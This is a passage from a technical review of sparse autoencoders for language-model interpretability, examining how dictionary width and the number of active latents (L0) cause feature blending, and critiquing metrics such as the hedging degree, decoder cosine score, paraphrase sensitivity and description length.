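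At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents (latents that almost never fire), which left an already narrow dictionary with fewer usable latents. A revised method for reviving dead latents improved the Matryoshka scores, most of all at low L0. The poor Matryoshka results at low L0 therefore partly reflect dead latents, not just the effect of having too few active latents. JumpReLU SAEs had a similar problem under Anthropic's default settings, which left about 200 of the 4,096 latents dead until the researchers changed the starting values.

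### From synthetic data to language models

The best L0 of 25 depends on the feature frequencies that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose. With many more moderately common features, the same 4,096 latents would cover a smaller share of the activity. They acknowledge that they do not know how strongly a language model's features overlap and correlate. They also tested data with lower and higher firing rates, but they scaled L0 in proportion instead of searching for the best value again, so those tests do not show whether the best L0 follows the activity of the covered features.

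Improvements on the benchmark may not carry over to language models. The second encoding step helped on synthetic data, but at the same setting it seemed to break SAEs on language models, and at weaker settings the developer could not distinguish its effect from noise.

Sparse probing, one of the usual tests for language models, can also miss errors in latent directions. Chanin ran a version of it on the synthetic SAEs, using up to 16 latents to detect each feature. Accuracy was above 99 percent for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a language model, shuffling an SAE's decoder directions among its latents left the score essentially unchanged, because the test uses only the encoder. Detecting hedging in a language model's SAE therefore requires a test that examines the decoder.

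## Measuring the effect of width in language models

There is no list of a language model's true features to check against, so Chanin and colleagues add latents to an SAE and look for a change that hedging should cause in the existing ones. If a latent for "city in the USA" contains some of "Detroit" only because "Detroit" has no latent of its own, adding one should remove that component. In an SAE without hedging, the existing latents should stay the same.

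### Adding latents to a trained SAE

The test starts from a trained SAE with $L$ latents and makes two versions of it. One version gains $N$ new latents, which point in random directions at first, and the other stays the same size. Both then train further on the same text. For each old latent $i$, the change $\delta_i$ is its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the unextended copy, with every direction scaled to length 1. The hedging degree is

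$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\big\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\big\| - \big\|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\big\|\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i$ is the part of the change that lies in the span of the $N$ new decoder directions. If those directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, then $P_{\text{new}} = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$. The second term is the same calculation for $N$ random directions. It corrects for chance, because even a random change has some component along any set of directions.

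For example, suppose an old latent points along $f_1 + 0.25 f_2$, roughly the blend that the single-latent SAE learned for a parent and child. When $f_2$ gets its own latent, the old latent becomes pure $f_1$, and its direction loses 0.243 along $f_2$. Activations in Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 entries, so 64 random directions capture about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or one-sixth, of the length of any change, which is 0.041 here. This latent therefore contributes $0.243 - 0.041 \approx 0.20$ to the sum.

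Chanin and colleagues compare only decoders, to keep absorption out of the score. They set $N$ to 64 for their main experiments because they wanted a number small compared with 2,304 but large enough to average out the peculiarities of any one new latent. On an SAE with 8,192 latents, the hedging degree rose with $N$ until about 250. It would be zero with 2,304 new latents in independent directions, because both terms would then equal the full length of the change. Hedging degrees are therefore comparable only at the same $N$ and in models with activations of similar size.

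The researchers trained each SAE on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, before the extension. They then trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. Most of the SAEs used activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and had widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The researchers also checked the results on Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

### Higher scores in narrow SAEs

Hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but did not reach zero in any SAE. The choice of layer made little difference. Very low L0 raised hedging degree somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than narrow width did.

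BatchTopK SAEs also scored higher than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty suppresses some of the hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in their toy model. But the two groups differed in other ways. The BatchTopK SAEs had a learning rate about four times as high, which could make the extended and unextended versions diverge more, and the score grows with that divergence. They also had an L0 of 25, against about 50 for the L1 SAEs. And because BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents, new latents leave fewer active slots for old ones, which could alter the old ones for reasons unrelated to hedging.

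An earlier experiment by the same researchers better shows how much of the change in the old latents lies along the new ones. They grew an L1 SAE on Gemma-2-2b from 64 to 512 latents, adding 64 at a time. About 40 to 50 percent of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2 percent for 64 random directions. The share fell as the SAE grew. The share does not depend on how far the latents moved overall, so a high learning rate would not inflate it the way it could inflate the hedging degree.

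### One new latent for CSS

Chanin and colleagues examined one such change by adding a latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents and training both versions as before. After training, the new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The researchers then ranked the old latents by how much of the new latent's direction each had lost.

The old latent that had lost the most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which specifies how a linked file relates to the page. The attribute is most often used to link CSS files, but it can also link other things, such as a manifest, which describes a web app. The pair therefore looks like a parent and child, where the "rel" latent had carried some of the CSS direction until CSS had its own latent.

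If the changes were random, the most affected of 8,192 latents would be very unlikely to be so closely related to the new one. But related latents often have similar directions, and that similarity could also explain why this one changed. Counting how often the two latents fire on the same tokens would help show whether they are a parent and child.

### How far to trust the hedging degree

Random directions are probably too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both new latents and training noise are likely to lie mostly in the high-variance directions. Suppose the new latents and the changes to the old latents lie within the same 500 of the 2,304 dimensions but are otherwise unrelated. The 64 new latents would then capture about 36 percent of the length of a typical change, while random directions would capture 17 percent. If each old latent had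 moved by 0.1, then even with no hedging, the hedging degree would be 0.019.

Some movement of this kind is likely even though both versions train on the same text, because small differences between two training runs can grow. A fairer baseline would use random directions that vary in the same way as the activations.

This problem is less serious for the experiment that grew an SAE from 64 to 512 latents. There, 64 unrelated directions could capture 45 percent of the squared length of the changes only if the changes lay within about 140 dimensions. This is not impossible, because very narrow SAEs concentrate on a few high-variance directions, but hedging is the more natural explanation.

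Hedging degrees are also hard to compare across widths, because the number of new latents stays at 64 while the average covers more old latents in wider SAEs. If each new latent removed a blend like the one in the earlier example from one old latent, and the other old latents did not change, the hedging degree would be about 0.10 in an SAE with 128 latents but only 0.0002 in one with 65,536, even though the affected latents were equally blended in both.

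The decline with width could therefore be partly arithmetic. If the score only halved each time the width doubled, that would not be evidence that the blends themselves had become smaller. Some real decline is still likely, because a narrow SAE lacks some quite common features, and a common child feature leaves a larger component in its parent's latent than a rare one does.

The same arithmetic makes the non-zero score at 65,536 latents weak evidence of hedging in wide SAEs. Averaging dilutes the effect of 64 new latents as the SAE widens, but not the effect of a drift in every latent. In the two examples above, the drift contributes almost a hundred times as much to the score at 65,536 latents as hedging does. The latents of wide SAEs could still contain traces of the many features that 64 extra latents do not cover.

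Increasing $N$ in proportion to width would not solve this. A 10 percent extension of the widest SAE would add about 6,550 latents, enough to span all 2,304 dimensions, so every change would lie entirely within their span. Measuring the change along each new latent separately, and keeping its sign, would be better. If hedging occurs, an old latent should lose a positive component of a positively correlated feature and a negative component of an anti-correlated one. The hedging degree discards this information because it uses only lengths.

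An old latent can really lose some of its component along a new latent even if it never blended two concepts. Suppose a single quality, such as a shade of colour, varies continuously, and its activations spread evenly over a 60-degree arc. One latent would point to the middle of the arc, at 30 degrees. With two latents, of which only the more active fires, each would cover half the arc, so the old latent would move to 15 degrees and the new one would settle at 45. The component of the old latent's direction along the new one would fall by 0.10, and hedging also predicts a fall, although this example involves only one concept.

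The score can also miss blending. Suppose an old latent represents a child feature whose parent has no latent. The old latent then contains some of the parent's direction, because the parent is always present when the child is. If the new latent represents the parent, absorption favors keeping that component in the old latent, which can then represent both features. The old latent's decoder need not change, so the score would not detect the blend.

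Synthetic data could show how much these problems matter. The features in *SynthSAEBench* are known, so one could add latents to its 4,096-latent SAEs and compare the hedging degree with how much of each missing feature the old latents actually contained.

### Disagreement between encoder and decoder

A score that needs no further training would be much cheaper. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues define a hedge score for a single latent from its encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$:

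$$1 - |\cos(e, d)|$$

They applied it to a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. For each of 50 families of concepts, such as a category and its members, they picked the latent that was most often the strongest on the family's members. The median score was 0.014 and the highest was 0.41. They concluded that hedging did not explain their results on these families.

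The median score does not agree with their other figures. They also give a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between encoder and decoder, and every cosine is positive, so the median score should be about 0.06. That would still indicate close alignment for most latents.

The larger problem is that hedging affects the encoder and decoder in much the same way, so close alignment between them does not rule it out. The best latent of the tied SAE in the earlier calculation is hedged, but its hedge score is zero because its encoder and decoder share one direction. Even if the encoder were exactly $f_1$ and only the decoder were hedged, at $f_1 + 0.1 f_2$, the score would be only 0.005.

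Absorption produces much higher scores. When a child's latent fully absorbs its parent, the parent's latent has encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, which gives a score of 0.29. Overlap between features can also raise the score, because an encoder may point away from directions that would make it fire wrongly. The low scores in *HiPACE* are therefore some evidence against strong absorption in these 50 latents, but almost none against hedging. They also cover only one SAE width, so they can't show whether widening helps.

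### Other evidence on width

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyzes what an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction. He shows that if a dictionary is trained with an L1 penalty and has the best possible latent activations, the optimal dictionary must put some of a missing child feature's direction into its parent's latent, as in the single-latent case.

Dorrell turned this argument into a test and applied it to five SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 24,576 latents. He took the 50 largest directions in each SAE's reconstruction error, calculated how strong the L1 penalty would have to be for the SAE to leave them out, and divided this value by the actual penalty. A ratio above 1 means that some latent could still lower the loss by taking up part of the error. On ordinary web text and Wikipedia, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 at every width.

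An SAE can pass this test and still hedge. An optimal narrow SAE passes because it has already merged the child features it has no latents for into their parents' latents. The result is consistent with hedging at all five widths, but it doesn't measure how much hedging there is.

Width did matter when Dorrell applied the same SAEs to computer code, which differed from their training text. Four latents exceeded the limit in the widest SAE, by 1 to 5 percent, compared with 18 in the narrowest, by up to 90 percent. On code, these latents were active mostly on whitespace. The narrow SAE thus missed more structure that it could usefully have captured, but this is a failure to fit new data rather than a blend learned in training.

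*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on words that have two senses. It measures what share of the latents active on such a word fire for both senses without clearly distinguishing them. This share ranged from 18 to 32 percent in the narrower SAE and from 22 to 33 percent in the wider one. It was higher in the wider SAE at four of the five layers tested.

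Extra width therefore did not remove this kind of overlap. But a latent that responds to both senses of "bank" may correctly represent the word itself, a feature the two senses share. Both SAEs are also much wider than those in which Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging, so the result does not contradict theirs.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives weak evidence for the opposite. It examines which latents change when a model is trained further on a task, using the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. In wider SAEs, a smaller share of the changes affected latents unrelated to the task, which may mean that they separate concepts better. The pattern was more consistent at layer 22 than at layer 7, where the share for one task rose from 20 to 40 percent and then fell back to 20 as width increased. A wider SAE also divides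 the same activity among different latents, which could change the share even if none of them were blended.

Standard benchmarks would be a simpler way to compare widths if their scores tracked mixing. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) tested nine of these benchmarks on published SAEs for Gemma. They first proved that allowing an SAE more active latents or larger errors never raises the lowest achievable mixing. They then compared pairs of SAEs in which one had no more active latents and no more error than the other, and expected a good measure of mixing to rate that SAE as at least as mixed as the other.

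None of the nine benchmarks clearly followed this pattern. For TopK SAEs, sparse probing gave the opposite order in 35 percent of pairs. A score based on a language model's judgment of how well a description fits each latent gave the opposite order in 89 percent of pairs, far worse than the 50 percent expected by chance.

Failing this test does not show that a benchmark is bad, because the proof concerns the least mixed SAE possible within given limits, not every trained SAE. Because of hedging, a wider SAE can have both a lower error at the same L0 and less mixing, in which case even a perfect measure of mixing would give the "wrong" order. Mencattini and colleagues do show that better benchmark scores do not necessarily mean less mixing, so a benchmark that improves with width is not enough to establish that hedging has declined.

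## Finding the right L0 in language models

L0 is easier to study than width because researchers can train SAEs with the same number of latents and vary only how many are active. Comparing these SAEs requires a metric that gets worse as latents blend features and that works without a list of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed two such metrics, both based on the decoder.

### Two scores from the decoder

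They described the decoder projection score in a September 2025 version of their paper. The score is based on the dot products of every input in a batch of $B$ with every one of the SAE's $h$ decoder directions. These $B \times h$ numbers are called projections, and the score is the $(n \times B)$-th largest of them across the whole batch. On average, each input then has $n$ projections at least that large. For example, with 50 latents, 1,000 inputs and $n = 20$, the score is the 20,000th largest of 50,000 projections.

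Mixing raises the score because a blended latent has a nonzero projection on inputs that lack its own feature. If features are perpendicular, a pure latent for $f_1$ has a projection of zero on every input without $f_1$. Where $f_0$ occurs without $f_1$, a latent along $f_1 + 0.2 f_0$ has a projection of about 0.2, and one along $f_1 - 0.2 f_0$ has a projection of about −0.2. More mixing therefore spreads the projections of irrelevant latents more widely around zero, which raises the values in the upper half of the spread.

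Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set $n$ near half the width. A much smaller $n$ would select latents that ought to be active, whose large projections reflect real features. An $n$ well above half would usually select a negative projection, which more mixing lowers. Exactly half can also be a poor choice, because it gives the median. Suppose the projections of an SAE with 32,768 latents follow a bell curve centred on zero. At $n = 12{,}000$ the score is 0.34 standard deviations, so it doubles when the spread doubles, but at $n = 16{,}384$ it is zero for any spread. Real projections may be lopsided enough for the median to move, but an $n$ somewhat below half is safer.

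The version published at ICML 2026 uses a simpler score that needs no inputs. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

If two latents have perpendicular features of their own but also contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a third feature, the cosine between them is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of the third feature have a cosine of 0.09 instead of zero. The absolute value stops positive and negative components from cancelling in the average.

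In the toy model with 50 features, both scores are lowest at the true L0 of 11. The cosine score's minimum stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so that their directions had to overlap. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the right L0 for the 25 most common features.

Even at the best L0, the latents of those narrow SAEs contained traces of the features that had no latent. So although a low cosine score identifies the best L0 for a given width, it does not show that the latents are free of other features. If a missing child feature is mixed only into its parent's latent, no other latent shares it, so the cosines may not change.

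The score mainly detects features that leak into a large share of the dictionary. If 100 of 32,768 latents contain the same extra feature, the pairs among them are fewer than one in 100,000 of all pairs, so they barely change the average. The score is also above zero without any mixing, because that many latents cannot all be orthogonal in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b. Random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0166, and adding 0.1 of one shared feature to every latent would raise this only to about 0.0185. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic mixing to dominate this background, which would require stronger mixing than in this example. Averaging over half a billion pairs makes even such a small change measurable, but other differences between SAEs could easily be as large.

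### The sweeps

To test the score on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, with three random seeds for each L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a billion tokens, with L0 values from 10 to at least 2,000.

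In all of these sweeps, the cosine score rose steeply at low L0, but the curves differed at higher L0. Llama's had a clear minimum, like the toy model's. Gemma's layer 5 curve had a long shallow stretch that contained its minimum. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the elbow of the curve, just before the score jumps as L0 falls, instead of the minimum. They put the elbow at around 200 and estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 is 200 to 250.

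They compared this with sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks. The best probing scores came at about the same L0 as the elbow. For layer 12, with 16 latents per probe, the F1 scale of the plot runs from about 0.78 to 0.84, so a poorly chosen L0 lowered F1 by only a few points.

This agreement is informative because the cosine score depends only on the decoder and sparse probing uses only the encoder, so the method doesn't guarantee that they will agree. But a person has to judge where the elbow is, and the evidence for the elbow rule comes from the same sweeps that suggested it. The large synthetic benchmark also showed that the best L0 for probing may not be the best for recovering feature directions.

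The probing tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each SAE, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. On Google's earlier collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, they found that width made little difference and that a larger L0 gave better probes.

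Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite this as evidence that a low L0 damages SAEs. The result shows that a low L0 makes probes worse, but blending is only one possible reason. An SAE with more active latents keeps more information about each input, which would help a probe even if every latent represented a single feature. Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAEs with the largest L0 at each width for their main experiments, and their results show no sign of an upper limit.

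The peak in the later sweeps is therefore better evidence. If extra information were all that mattered, probing scores should have kept rising beyond an L0 of 200, but they fell. However, a probe restricted to 16 latents could also lose accuracy because a high L0 spreads each concept over more latents, even if none of them blends concepts.

Even a well-chosen SAE may be a poor basis for a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE probes to several ordinary probing methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The L0 with the best sparse probing score is the best only among SAEs, and a classifier trained directly on the activations usually does better on these tasks.

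### Where the curves give no clear answer

At high L0, the cosine score rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs kept much higher probing scores. For JumpReLU SAEs, the cosine score helps identify an L0 that is too low, but it is little help in setting an upper limit above the elbow.

The likely reason is that JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as it must for more latents to fire. The average JumpReLU threshold was much lower and rose with L0, as did the variation in thresholds between latents. This fits their suspicion that each JumpReLU latent can stay near its own best threshold even when the overall L0 is high.

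A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the projections of training inputs onto the decoder directions for four BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12. With an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, which suggests heavy mixing. The spread was much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 a large hump of projections also appeared above 10. The researchers suspect that some latents had become purer at this L0 while others had become more mixed.

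The hump does not establish this, because a small group of latents that fire strongly on almost every input would also produce one, and those latents could be pure. 100 always-active latents would contribute 0.3 percent of all projections. Plotting the projections of each latent separately would show whether the hump comes from a few latents or from many.

A sweep also takes a lot of compute, because each L0 needs its own trained SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to find the right L0 within a single training run. Every 100 steps, their procedure measures the cosine score, averaged over the last ten steps to reduce noise. It divides the change in the score by the last change in L0 to estimate the slope $g$, and an optimizer then adjusts L0 to lower the score.

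The score is nearly flat just above the correct L0, so the estimated slope there is mostly noise. To keep L0 moving, the researchers replace $g$ with

$$g - b\,|g|$$

where $b$ is 0.1. Noisy estimates of 0.02 and −0.02, which would cancel, become 0.018 and −0.022, so L0 drifts slowly in one direction. The researchers want it to drift downward, because they start with a high L0 to avoid the lasting damage that a low one can do. As printed, the formula would make L0 drift upward under an optimizer that moves against the slope, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

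The procedure worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A change in L0 takes many steps to affect the score, so the optimizer can easily overshoot. The outcome depended on the starting L0, the value of $b$, the optimizer's learning rate and the limits on how far L0 could move at a time. Tuning all of these for a new model might be no better than running the sweep.

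Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They consider the cosine score more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the exact optimum. They recommend using it alongside tests such as sparse probing. They think the score is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

### L0 in published SAEs

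If an L0 of about 200 is right for models of this size, most published SAEs have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values recorded in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs, for every SAE also listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most of these SAEs had an L0 below 100, including many trained on large models.

The estimate of 200 to 250 is for one layer of one model, at a width of 32,768, so it does not apply directly to every SAE in the survey. Those SAEs cover many models, layers and widths, and a narrower dictionary needs a lower L0. Collections also often include several L0 values for the same layer, so the number of SAEs is weak evidence of which ones people use. But an L0 of 10 or 20 is so far below every elbow in the sweeps that it is probably still too low for a dictionary of similar width on a similar or larger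 model.

*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December, has many such SAEs. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with target L0s of 10 and 100 for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, plus a wider selection at four layers. The targets are the same for models with 270 million parameters and models with 27 billion. This makes the SAEs easy to compare, but if the right L0 varies with the model and the layer, fixed targets can match it only by chance.

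Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* groups the SAEs by L0 into small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150). It generally recommends medium as useful for most tasks, but notes that the best choice may depend on the use. It also suggests browsing latents on Neuronpedia to see what each kind of SAE learns. On this view, L0 sets how detailed a description the user gets. Even the large group's L0 is lower than the 200 or more that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for an earlier and smaller Gemma model.

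Researchers still use SAEs with a low L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the descriptions attached to latents still hold across languages, scripts and rewordings, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with SAEs that have 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. Its main result stayed the same when the experimenters varied width and L0. An overall comparison like this can hold even when individual latents mix features considerably, so the result doesn't show that a low L0 is correct, but it does show that some conclusions drawn from such SAEs don't depend on the exact L0.

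Other studies train SAEs at several L0s instead of choosing one. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models at target L0s of about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. This range extends well to both sides of the elbows in the sweeps. Readers can check whether a conclusion holds at each L0.

### Stability under paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues give a reason to keep L0 low. They measure sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. If rewording a sentence turns a latent off, that latent is a poor basis for explaining what the model does with the sentence's meaning.

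The TopK SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using ten million tokens, and tested on 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases. Latents counted as rare if they were active on between 0.5 and 5 percent of a separate sample of activations. The table averages over three widths and three random seeds per combination. In a near-tie, the lowest-scoring latent that TopK kept and the highest-scoring one it dropped had encoder scores less than 0.01 apart.

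| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Over the same range, the reconstruction error of the SAEs with 12,288 latents fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Common latents, active on at least half of the sample, stayed stable. Their sensitivity was 0.998 in SAEs with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, and 0.956 in SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$.

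Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to TopK's cutoff. As $k$ grows, TopK admits weaker latents whose scores are close together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. After a paraphrase, 94 percent of the active latents in the eighth closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent in the eighth farthest from it.

These results need not contradict the advice to raise L0, even if 128 is still below the correct L0 for this layer, because the two studies measure different qualities of a latent. Nobody has run the cosine or probing sweeps on these GPT-2 SAEs, so 128 could equally be above the correct L0. In that case, both sets of results would count against an L0 of 128.

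The average can fall without any latent becoming less stable. Suppose a text activates ten rare latents at $k = 32$, each with a 0.645 probability of surviving a paraphrase. At $k = 128$, the same ten are just as stable, but 20 weaker ones join them, each with a survival probability of 0.423. The average over all 30 is then 0.497, which matches the drop in the table. The real SAEs were trained separately, so their latents do not match one to one. A fair comparison would pair similar latents across values of $k$, or use only the 32 strongest latents on each text.

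Blending could even raise sensitivity. Suppose a text contains two related features, and a paraphrase preserves each one independently with probability 0.6. A pure latent for one feature fires on the paraphrase with probability 0.6, while a blended latent that fires when either is present does so with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. An SAE with too low an L0 might therefore score well on paraphrases partly because its latents are less specific. Sensitivity is useful for judging whether a latent reliably detects a broad topic, but it cannot show that the latent represents one concept.

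The way Huang and colleagues applied the SAEs may also exaggerate the crowding at the cutoff. They trained the SAEs on single tokens, but for the paraphrase test they averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector. That average contains weak traces of features from the whole passage, so many latents could have similar, low scores. The measured sensitivity also depends on the texts. The SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$ had a sensitivity of 0.585 on the 148 pairs but 0.467 on a larger set of 1,712.

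In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quadrupling both $k$ and the width lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.987 to 0.929. In Gemma-2-9B, where Huang and colleagues kept $k$ at 64 and quadrupled only the width, it fell less, from 0.672 to 0.647. The smaller drop fits their finding that width matters little, but they had no run with a different $k$ to compare it with.

At least in GPT-2, a change to training can also reduce some of the instability while keeping $k$ high for its lower reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues added a training term that compares a text with its paraphrase. For each latent active on the text, the term penalizes the SAE if that latent does not score higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cutoff. In GPT-2 at $k = 128$, this raised sensitivity on the larger set from 0.467 to 0.555 and increased reconstruction error only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. Sensitivity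 rose by only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen and did not improve in Gemma.

### Whether one L0 is correct

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat L0 as a value to get right. Their argument is simple in the toy model, where each input contains a definite number of features. They also prove that the blending in the earlier example with two latents and one active slot extends to any number of perpendicular features, for a TopK SAE that encodes and decodes with the same directions and has no biases. Suppose that latent $i$ is sometimes active while feature $j$ is present but has lost its place among the top $k$. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$ then changes the average squared error by approximately

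$$-2\,\varepsilon\,P\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the probability of this situation and $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$ is the average product of the two features' strengths when it occurs. As in that example, the costs of the blend grow only with $\varepsilon^2$, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

This theorem is a good argument against a low L0, but it does not identify one correct value. Its condition holds whenever any input has more than $k$ active features, which can happen even when $k$ equals the true average. BatchTopK avoided this problem in the toy model with five features, but the number of active features may vary far more in a language model.

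It may not be clear how many features are active. Suppose that the strongest feature on a token has strength 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, all in perpendicular directions. Keeping only the 10 strongest loses about 5.8 percent of the activation's squared length, keeping 50 loses 1.2 percent, and keeping 200 loses 0.3 percent. The pressure to blend features weakens steadily as the omitted features become fainter, but it never reaches zero. With strengths like these, there is no true L0, but beyond some point more active latents bring little improvement. An elbow followed by a long flat stretch, as at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, is roughly what one would expect.

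The best argument for treating L0 as a choice of resolution is that the right value depends on how the latents will be used. Someone who reads the active latents may not care about the weakly active ones, while someone who wants to reconstruct the activation accurately does. The right value also depends on the width of the dictionary and may differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a range of L0 values over which some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

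Training at a low L0 may not produce a coarser description made of clean latents, which is a problem for the resolution view. In the toy model with 50 features, too low an L0 corrupted every latent instead of leaving out the weakest. If language models behave the same way, someone who wants a short description should train the SAE near the elbow and then read only the 20 strongest latents on each input. Their sum would reconstruct the activation less accurately than an SAE trained at an L0 of 20, but each latent would keep the meaning it learned when enough latents could be active.

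The sweeps suggest that such damage is likely in SAEs with an L0 of 10 or 20 on models like Gemma-2-2b, but they show it only in averages over the whole dictionary. A direct check would adapt the method Peng and colleagues used for width, describing each latent of an SAE trained at an L0 of 20 as a combination of directions from an SAE trained at an L0 of 200. A coarse but sound latent should combine closely related concepts, such as several breeds of dog. A hedged latent should also contain concepts that merely tend to occur with its own, and negative amounts of concepts that tend not to occur with them.

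## Choosing width and sparsity by description length

The cosine score can help find an L0 for an SAE of a given width, but it doesn't determine how wide the SAE should be. Description length is a criterion for choosing both. It is the number of bits needed to write down the activations using a given dictionary, so it penalizes extra latents and extra activity in the same unit.

### Compressing images with a dictionary

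Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for an event of probability $P$, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, applied this to image patches of 8 by 8 pixels, each rebuilt from a few dictionary directions, or "atoms". They wanted the data to determine both the number of atoms and the number active in each patch. Their description has three parts:

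$$L(Y) = L(E) + L(A) + L(D)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of patches, $E$ the reconstruction error, $A$ the coefficients and $D$ the dictionary. The code includes the error, so it reproduces the image exactly. With a less accurate dictionary, $E$ takes more bits to encode.

If a patch uses $\gamma$ of the $p$ atoms, encoding it takes $\log_2 p$ bits for $\gamma$, $\log_2\binom{p}{\gamma}$ bits for which atoms are active, one bit for the sign of each coefficient, and additional bits for the coefficients' sizes. With five active atoms out of 250, the first two terms total about 41 bits. For each patch, the algorithm starts with no active atoms, repeatedly adds the atom that shortens the code most, and stops when no addition shortens it. A complicated patch can therefore use more atoms than a plain one without anyone having to set L0.

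The 2010 method chooses the dictionary's size by training a large dictionary and then removing atoms that lengthen the average code. For one test photograph, this reduced the dictionary from 512 atoms to 200. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, added a method that starts with an empty dictionary, adds an atom along the main direction of the remaining error, retrains, and repeats until the total description length stops falling. They compared the methods on a photograph of boats that takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed.

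| Method | Atoms | Bits per pixel | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing atoms | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Adding atoms, with full retraining | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Adding atoms, with brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its code is less than 2 percent shorter. Quite different dictionaries can therefore be almost equally good by this measure, which hardly matters for compression but is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret the number of atoms. Ramírez and Sapiro judged their dictionaries by compression, noise removal and texture recognition, and had no true atoms to compare them with.

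### The price of an active latent

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the idea to SAEs. They imagine a sender who encodes each activation with an SAE and transmits only the active latents, and a receiver who has the decoder and rebuilds an approximation. The number of bits per activation is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

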